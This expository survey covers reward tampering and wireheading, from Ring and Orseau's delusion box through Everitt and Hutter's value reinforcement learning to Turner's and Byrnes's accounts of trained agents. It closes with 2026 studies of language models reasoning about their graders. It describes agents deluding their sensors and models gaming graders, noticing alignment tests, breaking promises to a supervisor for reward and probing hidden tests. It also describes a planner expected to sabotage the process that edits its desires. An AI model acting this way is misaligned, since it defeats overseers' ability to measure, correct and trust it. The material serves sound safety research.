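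These requirements conflict with an owner's wish to correct the agent later. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must decide a great deal in advance. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* suggests a compromise in which the agent learns its reward function by an uninfluenceable process but ignores how changes to that process would affect its later actions. The agent would then have no reason to resist if the owner replaced a faulty process, but it would also have no reason to protect the process from anyone else.

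## Computing utility from observations or from a model of the world

An agent that judges plans by its current utility function has no reason to rewrite the function, but it may still gain by falsifying the function's inputs. Suppose the heating agent's function counts the minutes in which the thermometer reads 20 °C. A plan to warm the thermometer with the lamp then gets the highest possible score without any change to the function.

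### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies this problem with a hypothetical "delusion box" that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box, which turns the true observation into the one the agent receives. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. Heinisch describes the box as distorting perceptions before they reach the memory from which the agent calculates its utility.

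Ring and Orseau compare four agents. All are idealised agents like AIXI, with unlimited computing power, and they differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future:

| Agent | Utility | Constant use of the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations first meet the goal, otherwise 0; each step of delay halves its weight | Yes |
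| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation the agent predicts correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the more possible environments the agent has ruled out by a distant future step | No |

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, but it may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be its probability that there is a box, and r the average reward it expects without using one. Ring and Orseau compare a pessimistic estimate of using the box with an optimistic estimate of leaving it alone. Using it brings 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so it is worth at least P. Leaving it alone brings r if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

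P > Pr + (1 − P), or P(2 − r) > 1, or P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold rises from about 0.67 when r is 0.5 to about 0.91 when r is 0.9, because an agent that already does well has less to gain.

The agent may try to program the box much earlier if trying has no cost when the box doesn't exist, so that the agent still gets its usual r. Trying is then worth P + (1 − P)r, which is more than r for any P above 0 as long as r is below 1. The agent would therefore try the box as soon as it thought of it.

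The goal-seeking agent receives no reward from outside. Like version B of the heating agent, it computes its utility from its observations. If the box can produce the required observations in n steps and the real work takes m steps, using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻ⁿ and doing the work is worth at most 2⁻ᵐ. The agent therefore uses the box whenever P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. For example, if the goal is a reading of 20 °C, the room is at 10 °C and each step is one minute, the heater might need ten steps and the box one, which makes the threshold 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002. In a room at 19 °C, both need one step, so the threshold is 1 and the argument no longer shows that the agent would use the box.

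Computing utility internally therefore doesn't prevent an agent from using the box. In the cold room, the goal-seeking agent turns to the box on much weaker evidence than the reinforcement-learning agent needs, although this is because Ring and Orseau gave it a strong preference for speed. Evaluating future plans with the agent's present utility function doesn't help either, because the box doesn't change that function. Ring and Orseau remark that even a Gödel machine would not be prevented from using the box.

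The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations predictable. It makes some mistakes before it learns what kind of environment it is in, and each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining probability. If the agent starts with a probability of about 1/1,000 that there is a box, about ten mistakes are enough to convince it, whereas learning a complicated world in full detail could take thousands of mistakes. Once the agent is convinced, it can program the box to show it the same thing forever, so that it never makes another mistake.

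Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. It wants observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible, and an observation it wrote itself rules out nothing about the world behind the box. Using the box constantly would also hide the part of the environment it could learn the most from. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that can already predict the results of its actions, and they expect the learning version to behave the same way.

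They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports only the narrower claim that this agent does what its utility function was meant to make it do. A knowledge-seeking heating agent would be of little use to an owner who wants a warm room, because it might run the heater in every possible pattern to learn how the walls respond.

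### Survival

In the second half of the paper, the environment can also change the agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the program is either intact or replaced by a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to 0. A reinforcement-learning agent gets the maximum reward of 1 from the box at every step while its program is intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program.

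The reinforcement-learning agent can also keep watching for threats, because it only has to falsify the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace the whole observation, so they cannot see danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the delusion box. It might instead pursue its goal in the real world.

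### Tampering that appears in the history

Dewey expected agents that score whole histories not to tamper with their sensors, because he claimed the tampering would appear in their histories and lower their utility. This seems to contradict the result for the goal-seeking agent, which also has a utility function over histories.

The difference is in the function's inputs. Ring and Orseau's goal function takes only observations, while Dewey's utility function takes actions as well. The program for the box is part of the agent's action, so Dewey's function can take it into account. Suppose the heating agent starts at 17 °C and could produce the same three readings in two ways:

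| Actions | Readings | Score from readings only | Score from actions and readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat for three minutes | 18, 19, 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Program the box to show a warming room, leave the heater off | 18, 19, 20 | 1 | 0 |

A function of the readings alone must give both rows the same utility. A function that also takes the actions as input can give the second row a 0, but only if its designer wrote it to do so. A function can take the complete history as input and still ignore the actions, and an agent with that function would use the box.

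Dewey's claim therefore depends on a utility function that can detect tampering. This is easy if the history contains an entry such as "program the box". It is harder if the agent opens the curtains at noon and the sun falls on the thermometer, because opening the curtains is usually innocent. If a visitor puts a cup of tea next to the thermometer, the only sign may be a sudden rise in the readings. To score all these histories correctly, the function has to account for how the thermometer works and what could disturb it.

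### What a utility function can be about

Some people think that an agent can only care about its own perceptions. Peter de Blanc's 2009 post *The Domain of Your Utility Function* sets out their argument. The outside world affects a person's decisions only through the state of their mind, so they can only choose between anticipated experiences, such as more or less pleasure. On this view, someone who would die to save others must expect great satisfaction in the moments before death.

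De Blanc replies that this argument confuses the mind making the plan with the future mind the plan predicts. The planner can only use information it has now, but that information can include predictions about anything, such as how many people will be alive or how many will have ice cream. The planner can score those predictions directly, without first working out what it would be like to experience the outcomes. De Blanc points out that the resulting preferences still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

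A commenter on the post illustrates the difference with a choice between two pills. Your best friend is dying. Pill A cures him but leaves you convinced for the rest of your life that he died. Pill B lets him die but leaves you convinced that he is well and living far away, and makes you occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Someone who cared only about future perceptions would choose B, but the commenter expects most people to choose A.

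Another commenter objects that an agent has access only to its senses and its internal state. Before it can apply a utility function to the world, it must reconstruct the world from its perceptions. Any utility function over the world that an agent can calculate is therefore also a function of its perceptions.

This is true of the information available at the moment of choice, and it matches Armstrong's point that an agent's expected utility depends only on its history. That doesn't mean the agent must rank plans by what it will perceive later. The person choosing between the pills uses present perceptions, such as the labels on the bottles, to predict that the friend will live if he gets pill A. The person can also predict that later perceptions will wrongly suggest the opposite.

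De Blanc's reply establishes that an agent can have a goal about the temperature of a room. It doesn't explain how a designer would specify that goal for a machine that gets only thermometer readings. Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, gives two cases in which the obvious specification fails:

- A designer wants a superintelligent machine to cool the planet, gives it access to many thermometers, and tells it to minimise their readings. The machine immerses the thermometers in liquid nitrogen.
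- A designer wants a machine to find as many prime numbers as possible, and defines its utility as the value of a counter that records how many it has found. The machine increases the counter without testing any numbers.

Tyler thinks an agent can resist wireheading only if it judges changes to its goals by its current goals, and those goals accurately represent what it is supposed to bring about. In both of his cases, the agent could meet the first condition perfectly and still fail the second. He also doubts two other remedies. Blocking the agent's access to its utility function would set the designer against a superintelligent agent, and making the agent averse to changing its own goals would give it a reason to hire somebody else to change them.

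The prime-number case is easier to fix than the thermometer case. The designer can define utility as the number of different primes in a list that the machine produces. Primality has an exact mathematical definition, so the function can check every entry instead of relying on a counter. A program cannot apply the physical definition of temperature directly to the planet, so it can only use readings and its inferences about what produces them.

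### Hibbard's two steps

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes making inference about the environment part of the utility function. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the environment's state in that model, not directly from the observations.

For the heating agent, the model would have one variable for the temperature of the room and another for the temperature of the thermometer. The agent could learn to separate them by experimenting with the lamp. When the lamp goes on, the reading jumps from 17 to 20 °C within a minute, and when the lamp goes off, it drops back just as fast. The heater takes three minutes to produce the same rise. If a second thermometer on the far wall stays at 17 °C throughout, the simplest explanation is that the lamp warms the first thermometer and not the room.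 The agent can then compare two ten-minute plans:

| Plan | Predicted readings | Predicted room temperature | Utility from readings | Utility from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the room | 18, 19, then 20 eight times | 18, 19, then 20 eight times | 8 | 8 |
| Switch on the lamp, leave the heater off | 20 ten times | 17 ten times | 10 | 0 |

Everitt and Hutter report that Hibbard argued the approach also works if the agent is uncertain and its model is a mixture of several possible models. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to the lamp heating the whole room at once. The lamp plan is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and heating is still worth 8. The agent would choose the lamp if that probability were above 0.8, but only because it was wrong about what the lamp does. It would also have a reason to look at the far thermometer, since its utility depends on whether the lamp heats the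 whole room.

Hibbard's method requires the agent to learn a model that distinguishes the room from the thermometer, which it may be unable to do with only one sensor. The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so the function can't refer to a particular variable in the model. It has to contain a description that the agent can later match to part of the model. Hibbard accepts that any such description makes assumptions about the environment, so the approach can't work in every environment, but he expects it to work for agents that people design for the physical world.

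A designer's description of a variable can match a different variable from the one intended. Suppose the designer writes "the quantity that the heater raises by about a degree a minute and that the thermometer readings follow". The temperature of the room fits this description, but the temperature of the thermometer's bulb fits slightly better, because the readings follow the bulb even when the lamp is on. An agent that picked the bulb would compute utility from a learned model, as Hibbard recommends, and would still switch on the lamp. Hibbard supports his argument with worked examples, which show that the method can succeed when the description matches the intended variable, but not how often that would happen.

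Everitt and Hutter divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chess board, and the state of the agent's sensors. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, changing the sensors can't affect a plan's expected utility, so the agent has no motive to tamper with them. But a utility function over states of the world can still return the reward sensor's reading, because the sensors are part of the world. Such a function, like Heinisch's function that returns the agent's rewards, gives its highest score to a world with a broken sensor.

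They also consider utility functions that depend only a little on the sensors. If changing the sensors alters the utility of a state by at most ε, the agent can gain at most ε by deceiving itself. One way to get a small ε is to cut the description of the world into many short pieces, score each piece in the same way, and add up the scores. For example, an agent could hardly change a count of happy people everywhere by tampering with one machine. The method assumes that the sensors take up only a small part of the agent's description of the world, and that this description is laid out roughly like the world. It also assumes that people care about every part of the world about equally, so it would not help an owner who cares about one particular room.

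### Reward as evidence about utility

Hibbard's method requires the designer to write the utility function by hand. In Everitt and Hutter's alternative, value reinforcement learning, the agent learns the function from rewards. A principal, such as a chess judge, observes the state of the world and gives the reward that the true utility function assigns to it. The agent sees only what its sensor reports, and it can tamper with the sensor. The analysis covers a single action followed by a single reward.

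The agent predicts the reward in a state s in two ways:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r, taking into account anything the agent has done to the sensor.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function assigns r to the state, given what the agent believes about that function.

Everitt and Hutter assume that the two agree whenever the sensor is honest.

Treating reward as evidence does not by itself prevent wireheading. When the agent sees reward r in state s, it keeps only the utility functions that assign r to s. Its expected utility for that state is then r, so maximising expected utility is the same as maximising expected reward.

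In one example, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the true function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a false one, under which losing is worth +1.

| Plan | What the sensor will report | Value if the agent trusts the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position, leave the sensor alone | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, leave the sensor alone | −1 with probability 2/3, +1 with probability 1/3 | −1/3 |
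| Lose, fix the sensor at +1 | +1 | 1 |

The agent picks the last plan. It loses on purpose and then treats the forged reward as proof that it was supposed to lose.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint. The agent may take an action only if B and C give the same probability to every reward, in every state to which the action might lead. If it loses and fixes the sensor at +1, then B gives that reward a probability of 1, while C gives it 1/3, so the constraint rules the plan out. Everitt and Hutter prove that, for the actions that remain, the value of an action a is

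V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states s and utility functions u. The sensor's report no longer appears in the formula. The agent chooses the neutral position, because losing is worth −1/3 according to its present beliefs.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare the constraint to looking in a fridge for milk. Your belief about whether there is milk inside should change when you see the milk, not when you decide to look. A self-deluding action is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

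The constraint addresses the main weakness of Dewey's claim about sensors. The agent only has to compare two sets of probabilities, so the designer doesn't need to list the ways it could tamper or find the part of its model that represents the sensor. Finding that part may be impossible if the model is a neural network.

Some tampering still passes the test. If the chess agent considered the two functions equally likely, it could reverse the sensor, swapping −1 and +1, and both reports would still have a probability of ½ after a loss. The agent would then learn the wrong function. (Everitt and Hutter also list this reversal as permitted with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, but their definition rules it out after a loss, because it would double the probability of a report of +1.) The theorem shows only that the agent has nothing to gain from permitted tampering. Everitt and Hutter assume that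 an agent won't tamper without a motive, but note that it could do so by accident, or that somebody else could tamper with its sensors.

They tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four reward sensor settings. The sensor could be accurate, reverse the sign of every reward, or be stuck at −3 or 3, the lowest and highest possible rewards. The simulation had ten possible utility functions, and the agents could move directly to any state. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent inferred the probabilities of the ten functions to high precision. In most configurations of the simulation, only states with an accurate sensor satisfied its constraint.

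The simulation confirms the mathematics in a case that meets its assumptions. The agent already knew where each action led and what each sensor setting did. The experimenters also told it about two states in which the sensor was honest, and it worked out its beliefs about utility from the rewards it expected there. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens over many steps, when the two sets of probabilities agree only approximately, or when the true utility function isn't among the candidates. The constraint also forbids any action with even a tiny chance of leading to a state where the predictions disagree, and a real sensor always has some chance of failing. Everitt and Hutter suggest requiring agreement only on average.

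The choice of candidate utility functions also matters. If they include "utility is whatever the sensor reports", that function will fit every reward the agent ever sees, whether or not the sensor is accurate, so no amount of reward data can rule it out. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent might give such functions too little probability for them to affect its choices.

### What an agent cannot learn from reward alone

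*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies this limit in general. Each state has a true reward, but the agent may observe a false one, and its task is to earn high true reward. Random noise in rewards averages out over many observations, but corrupted rewards can be wrong in the same direction every time, like the readings of a thermometer warmed by a lamp, so taking more of them doesn't remove the error.

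The paper measures an agent by its worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the true reward the agent gets and the most it could have got, and the worst case is the largest regret across all the environments the agent might be in. The paper proves a "No Free Lunch" theorem, named after earlier results that no method works well on every problem.

Suppose a heating agent observes a reward of 1 per minute whether it uses the lamp or the heater. In one possible world, the reward for the lamp is false and its true value is 0. In another, the same is true of the heater. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it uses the lamp for a fraction p of the time, its regret per minute is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. The larger of the two is at least ½ for any p, however long the agent learns.

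The paper shows that agents that use Bayesian probability to work out which rewards are likely to be false, and to compensate for them, may still have close to the highest possible regret, even under strong simplifying assumptions. This doesn't contradict the results on value reinforcement learning, because the designers of the agent in Everitt and Hutter's simulation gave it information about where the sensor was accurate, in addition to its rewards.

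An agent that has only the rewards can reduce the danger by picking at random from the options that score well enough, instead of always choosing the highest. This method is called quantilisation. Suppose that 100 states have high observed rewards, and that the highest of these rewards is false. An agent that maximises observed reward goes to that state every time, while one that picks at random from the 100 goes there 1% of the time. The paper finds that quantilisation may be more robust when states with high rewards greatly outnumber the corrupt ones. The agent gives up some reward, since it often chooses a state that is good but not the best.

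Better feedback can solve the problem more directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so a fault there corrupts its only evidence. The paper also considers "decoupled" reinforcement learning, in which the agent can learn about a state's reward from elsewhere. For example, the heating agent might get reports on the bedroom from a thermometer in the bedroom, a camera in the hall that shows frost on the window, and the owner in the kitchen, who was in the bedroom a minute ago. If at most one of these sources can be wrong, any two that agree must be right, and the agent can discover that the lamp has made the thermometer give a false reading. This works whether the agent computes the final reward itself or receives it from a box on the wall. It fails if the same fault can affect several sources, for instance if the owner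 reads the temperature off the bedroom thermometer.

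## Whether a trained system pursues its reward signal

The arguments about delusion boxes and self-modification start with an agent defined to maximise reward or utility. Designers of real systems often start with a neural network and use reward to adjust it. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that the resulting system need not aim at reward. He also argued that a reward function determines how training changes the agent, and so is not a kind of utility function, which measures how good outcomes are.

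### One policy-gradient update

Turner's argument mainly concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not use a model of the world to plan. The simplest is REINFORCE.

Suppose the heating agent is at 19 °C, where its policy depends on one adjustable number, θ. It heats with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise leaves the heater off. After an action a brings a reward r, REINFORCE changes θ as follows:

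θ ← θ + α × r × (d ln P(a)/dθ)

The last factor points in the direction that makes the latest action more likely. It equals 1 − p for heating and −p for leaving the heater off. If θ = 0 and α = 1, the agent heats with probability 0.5, and choosing to heat once has these effects:

| Reward for heating | New θ | New probability of heating |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
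| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |

The reward sets the size and sign of the change to the policy. The policy takes a temperature as input and outputs a probability, so the reward is neither its input nor its output. If the owner stops training and unplugs the box that sends the rewards, the agent keeps heating with probability 0.62. Some designs do feed past rewards to the policy, but the update does not require it. All of this holds whether the reward comes from the box or from the agent's own code.

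The same example shows how a reward differs from a utility. Adding 1 to every utility leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but adding 1 to every reward can change what the agent learns. Suppose the box gives 2 for heating and 1 for leaving the heater off, instead of 1 and 0. If the agent happens to leave the heater off, the update lowers the probability of heating to 0.38, although heating is still the better action. Under the original rewards, the same choice would not have changed that probability.

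However, the extra 1 cancels out on average. With either pair of rewards, the expected change in θ is 0.25, in favour of heating. Policy-gradient updates increase expected reward on average, so a designer can reasonably call reward the objective of the training process. Some of Turner's critics accept his account of the mechanism and object only to his refusal to use the word "objective". What the policy itself ends up aiming at is still disputed.

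### What training selects for

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the robot becomes capable enough to understand that the button changes its network. It could seize the button, but that would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. If it cares about clearing up rubbish by then, it has a reason not to seize it. A realistic agent reasons the same way, judging self-modification by its current utility function, though the robot's goal came from training rather than from a designer. The robot might still want to control the button, but to stop people changing its goals rather than to get reward.

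Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Selection for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies reward. If the heating agent has no lamp during training, policies that aim at a warm room, a reading of 20 °C or receiving a reward of 1 all do equally well.

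This reply defeats the claim that training must produce reward seekers, but it holds only while reward occurs together with the things that usually accompany it. If the agent sometimes switches on the lamp during training, the updates favour the lamp over the heater whenever the lamp brings the reward sooner. Turner accepts that a system that happens to press its reward button early in training will become more likely to press it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can foresee the effects.

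Another objection relies on theorems that guarantee methods such as Q-learning eventually find the policy with the highest return. These theorems require the learner to keep trying every action in every state. Turner points out that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself, and that people can keep avoiding a drug because they have never tried it.

Turner makes some exceptions. AIXI would pursue reward because it is defined to do so, as would any planner that predicts the reward signal for each plan and picks the plan with the highest total. He also grants that training on many different tasks might favour thoughts about reward, since these would be useful in all of them, while knowledge of mazes helps only with mazes. In 2025, he added that he had overlooked the effect of pretraining. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement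 learning starts, so that later training may well strengthen thoughts about them.

### A planner whose desires change

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes describes an agent that falls between AIXI and a simple policy. The agent learns a model of the world and learns to predict its rewards. It cannot run the true reward function on imagined situations, so it uses its predictions to choose plans. *Reward Function Design* makes the same point about planning with a learned value function, and adds that training brings this function closer to the true reward but that the two differ in unfamiliar situations.

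Byrnes redescribes the agent as a planner, which has desires about the things in its model of the world, and a "demon", which edits those desires to fit the reward signal. If the planner rates an outcome at 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the rating. The demon does not understand the world, so it uses rules of thumb, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time.

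What the planner ends up wanting can therefore depend on the order in which it learned things. Suppose the heating agent has one weight for "the room is warm" and another for "the box sends a 1", and scores each minute by adding the weights that apply. After each minute, the editor changes those weights in proportion to the error in the predicted reward. If the agent first learns about warmth alone, that weight rises to 1. The agent may later discover the box, but its predictions are already correct, so the box gets no weight. If it learns about both together from the start, each weight settles at 0.5. These are the scores for three ten-minute plans:

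| Plan | Warmth learned first (weights 1 and 0) | Both learned together (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the room, leave the box alone | 8 | 8 |
| Fix the box at 1, leave the heater off | 0 | 5 |
| Heat the room and fix the box at 1 | 8 | 9 |

The agent with equal weights has what Byrnes calls a weak wireheading drive. It wants a higher reward, other things being equal, but will not give up a warm room for it. Byrnes thinks nearly all people have such a drive, and that few if any have the strong kind, where a person cares only about reward. Either agent's weights can also change later. If the agent finds itself in a cold room with the box stuck at 1, the reward exceeds its prediction and the editor increases the weight on the box.

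Byrnes describes two more factors that could affect whether a wireheading drive appears. Credit may go mainly to events slightly before an unexpected reward, which would make a desire for the signal itself less likely. Learning may also be biased towards simple functions of the senses, which could lead the heating agent to value the thermometer reading over the temperature of the room.

At any one moment, the planner resembles a utility maximiser, because its current desires rank the futures it can foresee. The planner and editor together form a reinforcement learner, driven by a reward from outside the planner. The agent therefore has both this reward and something like a utility function, which changes to fit the reward. Byrnes avoids the word "utility" because the editor's rules of thumb can leave the desires inconsistent. For example, the planner might rate the same plan highly or poorly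 depending on how it represents the plan.

A planner that understands this arrangement may also have desires about the editor. Byrnes would not mind if his brain made him prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if it made him stop loving his children. He expects the planner to sabotage its editor by default, unless it comes to want the editing to continue.

In Byrnes's account of the brain, even the reward is partly internal. When someone low on salt thinks of eating a salty cracker, the brain uses what it has learned to predict that doing so will provide salt. The brainstem combines this prediction with information about how much salt the body needs, and rewards the thought before the person has eaten anything. Byrnes supports this hypothesis with neuroscience but does not test it.

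### Reward as evidence about a hidden quantity

If the signal that changes an agent's desires need not be what the agent wants, a theory of motivation has to explain how that signal relates to what the agent does want. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) starts from two demands that philosophers and psychologists make of reward. It should be simple enough to match the innate signals that train a brain, and it should be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve.

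One view holds that reward consists of innate signals from things such as food, sex and injury. This implies that love and science are only means to getting more of those signals, and that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. Another view, which de Font-Reaulx finds in Juechems and Summerfield, holds that reward is the satisfaction of goals that people acquire. But if people learn those goals, something must already have guided the learning.

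De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to maximise. He compares them to signals from the retina, which help the brain judge how far away a tree is, though the judgement is about the tree and not the retina.

Formally, a parameter θ (unrelated to the θ in the policy-gradient example) determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent never observes the true parameter, θ*. After each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on the step and on θ. The agent learns from o as it would from reward in the standard framework, but unlike that reward, o does not define the agent's task.

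A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible θ, updates these probabilities after every observation, and uses them to compute the average value of each option. De Font-Reaulx states that the agent's estimates approach the true values if its model is well specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading. Everitt and Hutter likewise treat reward as evidence about a true utility function, and the agent in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* must also estimate a reward it does not perceive.

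The agent does not need Bayes' rule, however. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, adjusts the estimated value V of a state after each step. De Font-Reaulx keeps its update and puts the observation where the reward would go:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[o + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The estimates still converge to the true values if the learner keeps a separate entry for each state, the usual technical conditions hold, and the signal is conditionally unbiased. That means that, for any given step, the signal must equal the basic value on average:

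E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

Suppose a meal has a basic value of 2 and its taste gives a signal of 1 or 3 with equal probability. Over many meals, the errors cancel. De Font-Reaulx describes a case where learning fails: healthy eating has basic value for the agent, but the agent's signal responds to sugar. If a cake has a basic value of −1 and always gives a signal of +2, the agent learns to value it at +2, and eating more cake never corrects the mistake.

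De Font-Reaulx also argues that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because it would be manufacturing misleading evidence about its own target. This applies to an agent that knows where its signals come from and discounts the false ones, but not to the simple learner, which treats o exactly as an ordinary learner treats r. Given the same stream of numbers, both learners would form identical estimates and learn to value a button that produced large numbers. Calling the number evidence changes behaviour only if the agent can also judge whether the evidence is good. In De Font-Reaulx's everyday example, someone who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less, without having taken a bite.

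De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. This is a reply to the objection that the theory seems to require an objective value for the mind to track. For example, a man might organise his life around holiness, and a psychologist could explain everything he does in those terms even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes the man's judgements of value accurate as a separate question.

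The reply avoids a commitment to objective value, but giving θ* a role in the agent's mind is not enough for the convergence result. A signal can be unbiased or misleading only if there is a true θ* to compare it with. If there is no fact about whether the agent's mind tracks health or sweetness, there is also no fact about whether sugar misleads it. This is less of a problem for a machine whose designer has specified the target, such as the owner's actual comfort.

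### Language models and their graders

Turner's argument leaves open the empirical question of whether a system pursues its reward signal when it can represent the process that scores it. Recent studies have examined this in language models. During training, a grader, which is either a program or another model, scores each response.

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that are not part of the task's scenario. An automated monitor found that such reasoning increased over training, both in tests of ability and in alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended.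 In the alignment tests, the share of samples explicitly mentioning that the task might be a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also rose in a task where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend.

Safety training had uneven effects. In a coding task that was impossible to complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. Two other tests changed much more:

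| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in released o3 | Misconduct before | Misconduct in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records under pressure to falsify them | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Answering questions when a high score has unwelcome consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the first row means that o3 learned to behave well for the intended reasons or that it stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

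A system can reason about a grader without aiming to please it, just as a programmer who wonders what the hidden tests check may only want the program to work. The forum post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* also complains that it is unclear what lies outside "the narrative of the scenario". *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) offers a more precise measurement, in which a second model reads the first model's private reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader and whether it treats the grader as a reason to answer.

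*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a task in which reward conflicts with instructions. The model is instructed to give one kind of number, while a hint indicates that the opposite kind will earn reward. A late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or the released model did. It also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade" but not ones labelled "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying any hint. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that the developers did not want this. The task is artificial, though, and a model could take the hint as part of a puzzle.

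Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether beliefs about the grader cause behaviour. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If f is the style and R is how often a copy uses it, the measure is

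R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(users prefer f, grader prefers the alternative)

A positive number means that the model favors the grader's preference. Changing only that preference would not test this, because a model that aims to help users might infer that users share the grader's preference.

To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known party. The measure usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The team attributes this to incomplete training of that model, which initially leaned towards the grader.

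They then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from before safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, their tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law rose during training. The rise was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. There was little change in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints are just better at learning from documents.

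In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting the task finished and the other wanting honesty. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
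| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks when trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In one comparison of coding styles, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The evidence that the tendency grows during ordinary training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

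Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. As an example of behaviour aimed at the grader, Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about a task's hidden tests.

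These results are evidence against expecting reward-focused reasoning to be rare in language models, as Turner's 2025 note had allowed. They fit his account of the mechanism, since an update can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader wants just as it can strengthen a habit of picking up rubbish. But they do not show that the models value the reward signal itself. In the experiments with documents, the models followed what they had learned about a grader's preferences and did not need to receive a reward value.

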